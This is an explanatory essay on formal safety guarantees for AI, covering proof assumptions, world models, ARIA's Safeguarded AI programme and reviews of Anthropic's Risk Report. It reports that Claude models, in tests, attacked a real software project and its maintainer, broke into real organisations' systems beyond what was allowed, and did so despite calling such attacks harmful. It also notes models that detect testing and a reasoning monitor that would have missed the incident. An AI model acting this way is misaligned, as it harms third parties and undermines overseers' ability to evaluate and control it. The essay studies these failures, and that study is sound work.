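Researchers might predict a model's behavior better by understanding how it works than by extending a trend. The commenter at The Bulwark explained in one sentence about a funnel why a slot filled up, and researchers have used compact proofs to turn similar explanations into guarantees for very small networks. But it is easy to find an explanation after the fact, so a stricter test is to write down a forecast before running the model.

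In his blended loops, Jones added a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state and gradually increased its strength. The repeating text "is it is it" vanished at a precise strength. Just beyond that point, the loop still stays near the old text for a while before moving away, and he wanted to predict how long.

He calculated how the model's output responds to small changes in its input. Close to the vanishing point, a single number u describes the loop well. If ε is the amount by which the added strength exceeds the critical value, then every two steps u changes by about

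−(4.83 × ε + 25.4 × u²).

The loop slows down when u is near zero, and it takes about π/√(4.83 × 25.4 × ε) of these changes to get past this stretch. If ε is 0.00001, that is about 90 changes, or 180 steps. Jones then made 48 such forecasts at four other vanishing points, and fixed each one before running the test. Forty-two were within one round of the measured time, and the other six were 3% to 5% too short.

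These forecasts are impressive for a network with half a billion weights, but they predict only how long a loop with a fixed prompt stays near one text, and Jones had to search for the interesting settings first. He also found that a meaningful label can be a poor guide to a model's stability. One of his lists of numbers, built from sentences about philosophy, caused chaos at 6.8% of the settings he tried, and knowing what the list stood for would not have helped a researcher predict which settings those were. Three random lists of the same size caused chaos at 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5% of settings.

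Nobody can yet explain a large chatbot well enough to predict what it will do across the range of prompts people write. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes researchers at Anthropic who said in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it produces the behaviour they see. Interpretability has progressed since then, but even Somani's rebuilt model failed on a prompt outside the list a computer had checked.

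Asking the model what it would do is unreliable, though it would be much easier, and an incident in July 2026 shows why. In a test by UK AISI, which had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

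The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When the testers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful, but it still attacked in the replays. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

The testers' question and the original task are different inputs to the same function, so the two outputs need not agree. A model's statements can still be useful evidence, but only after someone has measured how often models take actions they have called harmful. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating real use and observing what the model did. This method works only if the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the simulation. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less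 often but stated more often that they were being tested, so we can't be sure they would behave as well in real use.

### What would settle the dispute

Variation caused by server load does not prevent a guarantee, because developers can remove the variation or test the model under normal load so that a statistical guarantee covers it. It causes more trouble for investigators, who may be unable to reproduce an incident exactly.

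Sensitivity rules out some guarantees but not others. If a model answers two wordings of a question differently, nobody can prove that it gives the same answer for every wording. But it can still satisfy a different specification, such as never producing a certain token. Smooth trends in average performance can't establish either guarantee, because a hard guarantee has to cover the worst case, which may not improve when the average does.

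The dispute is therefore about whether people can find out enough about a network's worst case, and this can be measured. Choose a property, such as a limit on the probability that a model takes a forbidden action, and a set of inputs. Let U be the lowest limit that anyone can prove for all these inputs, and let L be the highest value that an attacker can actually produce. The true worst case lies between L and U, so the gap

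U − L

measures how much remains unknown. For the network with two ReLU units, an attacker can reach L = 1, so plain intervals leave a gap of 1 and bounds made of straight lines close it.

Researchers could measure this gap for a series of increasingly large language models, using the same property and amount of computing for each. If the gap stayed small, unpredictability would not be preventing proofs. If U soon rose to 100% while attackers found almost nothing, Worden would be right in practice that nobody can prove anything useful about large networks, even though such proofs exist in principle. If L were high, the model would be unsafe regardless of any proof.

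The yearly verification contest already provides a rough version of this measurement for other networks, and its 2026 winner failed to settle more than a third of the questions about small vision transformers. No comparable series of measurements seems to exist for whole chatbots. Both sides are mostly extrapolating from much smaller networks, or from tests that can raise L but never lower U.

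## Whether a proof holds outside its assumptions

A lid over the left end bin of a Pachinko machine keeps every ball out only if nobody lifts it, and a proof can't ensure that nobody will. Every guarantee about a real machine depends on conditions like this, which people have to check by measuring and inspecting the machine. Someone can therefore accept every proof about an AI system and still doubt that the system is safe.

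### Specification, world model and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe what a proof would need in order to cover an AI system's effects on the world. The group of 17 includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. Their framework has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
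- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The cart that a neural network drives towards a wall has all three. Its world model includes brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², the specification is that it never hits the wall, and the verifier is the calculation of the stopping distance. At 10 m/s, the switch applies the brakes when 11.4 metres of track remain. If rain has halved the braking force, the cart hits the wall at

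√(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 11.4) ≈ 6.6 m/s.

The calculation contains no mistake, but it describes a cart with better brakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be inexact as long as it covers every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution. A proof can then hold even when the exact conditions are unknown, provided they lie within the range the model allows. For example, an engineer could assume only that the brakes slow the cart at a rate of at least 2 m/s². The cart would then have to brake much earlier, but the guarantee would hold in the rain.

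### What became of the programme

The largest attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple started it in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's proposed actions.

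The plan has since changed considerably. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof.

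ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later dropped its planned second phase of work on physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan allowed for the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, but events ruled this out. A gatekeeper does little good if people can run equally dangerous models without one. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, published a revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, which adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and it ends in late 2027.

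ARIA's programme has moved towards software, where a world model can be nearly exact. This change is only weak evidence against the framework, because ARIA doesn't report that anyone tried to model the physical world precisely and failed. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

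### Why physical systems get estimates

Critics of the framework argue that proofs are about symbols, and that no engineered physical system comes with a proof that it will behave well. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain design errors, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If perfect software removed a fifth of the failures, 40% of missions would still fail.

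Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. The critics say that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

A perfect simulation would also need the body's starting state. In 2024, researchers at Google published a 1.4-petabyte map of one cubic millimetre of human brain. The whole brain is about a million times larger than that piece. Societies may be even harder to simulate. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, a verifier would have to know who will read it, what they already believe and whom they will tell.

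Even software is hard to model when the specification covers other people's computers. A programmer can prove that a program resists attack, because the proof only has to describe that program. To prove that the program can't harm any other computer, the programmer would need a description of every system it might contact, including flaws nobody has discovered.

### Omohundro's reply

In a 2024 online discussion, Omohundro agreed with most of the critics' specific points but argued that every branch of engineering already has precise models of its field. A handbook of mechanical design contains equations for gears, springs and bearings, and tables of how much load each can carry. Engineers get these from physics and experiments, and use them to bound the probability of failure.

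He also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. His example is a weight on a spring. Conservation of energy limits how far it can swing, just as it limits how high a bouncing Pachinko ball can climb. If E is the total energy and k the stiffness of the spring, the weight never moves further from its resting point than

√(2E/k).

If the stiffness is at least 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most half a joule, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting position, however long it swings and wherever it started within that energy limit.

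This answers the demand for perfect data well, but only for systems with a quantity like energy that is easy to bound. Nobody knows of such a quantity that separates harmful viruses from harmless ones. Omohundro notes that known physics correctly describes everything in ordinary life, but knowing all the laws doesn't remove the difficulty the critics raise, which is calculating what those laws imply for a human body.

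Omohundro describes engineering models as a stack of layers, each relying on the one below. A proof about a program assumes that the computer's memory keeps what the program writes there. The Rowhammer attack breaks this assumption, because repeatedly reading some memory cells can change the contents of neighbouring cells. The proof remains valid, but the machine no longer behaves like the one in the proof. Omohundro concludes that engineers need to model the electronics as well, and that the level of detail should depend on the adversary. Weak models often suffice against ordinary people, but a powerful AI would search every layer for a gap.

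Supporters of proofs can add that any property a system is guaranteed to have must have a proof. Kurt Gödel showed this for the standard logic of mathematics, where whatever holds in every possible world that satisfies certain assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. But his theorem doesn't help anyone find the proof, and it doesn't show that our world satisfies the assumptions. A system can also have a property that isn't guaranteed, just as a bridge can stand for centuries although the known facts about its steel don't guarantee that it will.

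The safety record of bridges offers evidence for both sides. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. Precise models made bridges at least 60 times less likely to fail, but a few still collapse.

Omohundro also expected AI to become good at finding proofs, and it has. But as proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects people's trust to depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions. People can't use a theorem prover to check an assumption about how well a cart's brakes work in the rain.

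### A DNA synthesiser with a proof

Both sides of this debate use DNA synthesisers as an example. These machines build DNA to order, adding one letter at a time to a chain made from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Suppose experts have listed a dangerous 200-letter sequence that the machine must never make. Before each new letter, a small control program checks whether that letter would complete the sequence, and blocks it if so.

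The proof starts with an empty chain, which doesn't contain the sequence. If a chain doesn't contain the sequence yet, adding one letter could only complete it at the end, and the program rejects any letter that would do so. The program therefore never orders the machine to build the sequence. This covers all 4^200 (about 2.6 × 10^120) possible 200-letter chains, and it holds even if a superintelligent AI submits the request.

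The proof is about the program's commands, but the danger comes from the molecules. Suppose each step of the chemistry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a wrong letter, independently of the other steps, and all three wrong letters are equally likely. The program allows an order that differs from the listed sequence by one letter, and about one in 3,700 of the molecules made for that order will match the listed sequence by mistake, or about 270,000 in a batch of a billion.

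The designers can fix this by also refusing every sequence that differs from the listed one in five letters or fewer. At least six particular mistakes then have to happen in the same molecule, so for any permitted order of 200 letters the probability is at most

(1/3,000)^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^-21.

In a batch of a billion molecules, the chance that any has the listed sequence is at most about 1 in 700 billion. The guarantee is hard for the commands but only statistical for the molecules. This bound depends heavily on the measured error rate, and would rise to about 1 in 700,000 if the chemistry made a mistake once in 100 steps. It also leaves out mistakes that add or skip a letter, and it would not hold if one fault caused several mistakes at once.

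The full safety case needs at least four assumptions:

| Assumption | How people can check it |
|---|---|
| The control program does what the proof says | A proof checker |
| The machine follows commands, with a known rate of independent errors | Measurements on samples |
| This machine is the one in the proof, and nobody has altered it | Repeated physical inspection |
| Every dangerous sequence is on the list or close to a listed one | The judgement of biologists |

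If q₁ to q₄ are the probabilities that each assumption is false, the probability that at least one is false is at most

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the proof makes q₁ practically zero, careful work brings q₂ and q₃ down to 1 in 10,000 each, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the list omits something important. The total is 1.02%, nearly all of it from the list. A better proof of the program would hardly change that total, but another year of work by biologists might. In practice, too, some assumption of this kind will usually account for most of the total.

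The critics' argument about simulating human bodies doesn't apply to this machine, because harm isn't part of what is proved. Biologists decide which sequences are dangerous, and the program only compares letters. But some supporters of the framework hope to prove that the risk from any sequence, including new ones, stays below a stated limit, which would require a model of biology that nobody has.

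The third assumption is also hard to check. A customer can run a proof checker at home but can't see whether the machine in a distant laboratory matches the proof. Chatbot users have the same problem because they can't tell which program is answering them. Ammann lists this as an open problem, since people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using.

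### Safety beyond the machine

The listed sequence could still cause harm even if a synthesiser satisfies all four assumptions. Someone might make it on an older machine without the control program, or a laboratory with permission to make it for a vaccine might store it badly. Some critics therefore argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, their employers and the law, and that a proof about one component shouldn't be called a guarantee of safety.

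They are right about the word "safety", but the proof can still be useful. If every manufacturer had to install the control program, a dangerous route would become much harder to use. That would require governments and companies to agree, and ARIA's experience with gatekeepers suggests that agreement can be harder to obtain than the proof.

People also change their behaviour in response to a system, which Dalrymple and colleagues use as an argument against relying on tests. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, then fail more often as human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The same change would invalidate a proof whose world model assumed polite drivers. A cautious model could allow for aggressive drivers, but a car that had to be provably safe whatever other drivers did might not be able to drive at all.

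The specification also involves social choices. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide collectively how much risk is acceptable. If a vaccine laboratory and its neighbours disagree about the acceptable level, a verifier can work with either answer but can't determine which is right.

### The tests that were connected to the internet

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that a misconfiguration had for months left the internet connected in tests it had assumed were offline. The tests measured how well its Claude models could break into computers, using exercises from an outside partner. In each exercise, the model had to find secret information on a fictional target machine, and was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. In four incidents, involving four different models, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

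Anthropic first reported three of these incidents on July 30 and traced the false assumption to a misunderstanding with its partner. It didn't find the fourth, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Nobody had claimed to prove that these tests were safe, so the incidents don't refute any proof, but they show how easily a valid proof could have been worthless. If everything a model can reach is simulated, none of its actions can harm a real company, however capable or badly behaved the model is. A verifier that took that assumption from the instructions would have approved every attack.

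Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That supports putting limits around a neural network, as long as somebody checks the limits. A formal safety case might have helped, because its designers would have had to write down "no route to the internet" as an assumption. An automatic attempt to connect before each test could then have exposed the error. Ammann's plan also includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model as a system runs, and a single reply from a real website would have contradicted a world model with no internet access.

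The next safeguard was the models' own behaviour, and it also failed. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that reading in September, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 saw clear signs that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger hints, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

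Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They never included a hacking exercise with conflicting evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution. One of the company's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Other safeguards would have blocked the incident, but they were switched off for the test or didn't exist yet. Much as separate versions of a program can fail on the same inputs, two layers of protection that rely on the same false assumption can fail together.

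### Reassurance from limited abilities

No developer has a proof that its most capable models won't cause a catastrophe, so developers offer arguments instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to make its case on misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer didn't intend. One claim is that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". The seventh, that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, corresponds to the requirement that a world model cover every relevant effect.

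Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or to training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

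Limited ability is a form of protection, as with the chess player who has only a king and a bishop. But that player's limits follow from the rules of chess, whereas developers infer a model's limits from tests. Passing a test can show that a model has an ability, but failing one may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or that the model performed below its ability. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that a model may have stronger hidden abilities than expected.

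This kind of assurance also goes out of date. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so a judgement about July's models is little evidence about next July's. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that the margin may be small. With much greater access to the company's data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

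The reviews therefore give expert judgement on particular models at a particular time. They contain no theorem about all inputs and no proved bound on a failure rate. A hard limit on what a model can reach would still apply as the model improved, if its assumptions also held against the stronger model.

### Attacking verified systems

Experiments could settle whether guarantees hold in the real world, but more proofs won't, because the disagreement is about the proofs' assumptions. One team could build two systems for the same purpose, one verified and one ordinary, and pay experts to attack them, with the same time and money for each. For each successful attack on the verified system, the testers would record which assumption had failed. If the attackers broke both systems equally often, the proof would have added little security. If they needed far more effort to break the verified one,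 Omohundro's case would be much stronger.

ARIA has started funding something similar for software. Its 2026 call for proposals had one track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation.

Physical tests are further behind. In 2024, a supporter and a critic of the framework discussed a bet on whether anyone could design a mechanical lock, prove that it can't be picked, and build it by the end of 2026. Experts would then have a year to try to pick it. Even this small project needs a definition of "picking" that covers tools nobody has invented yet. The supporter later put his chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had begun.
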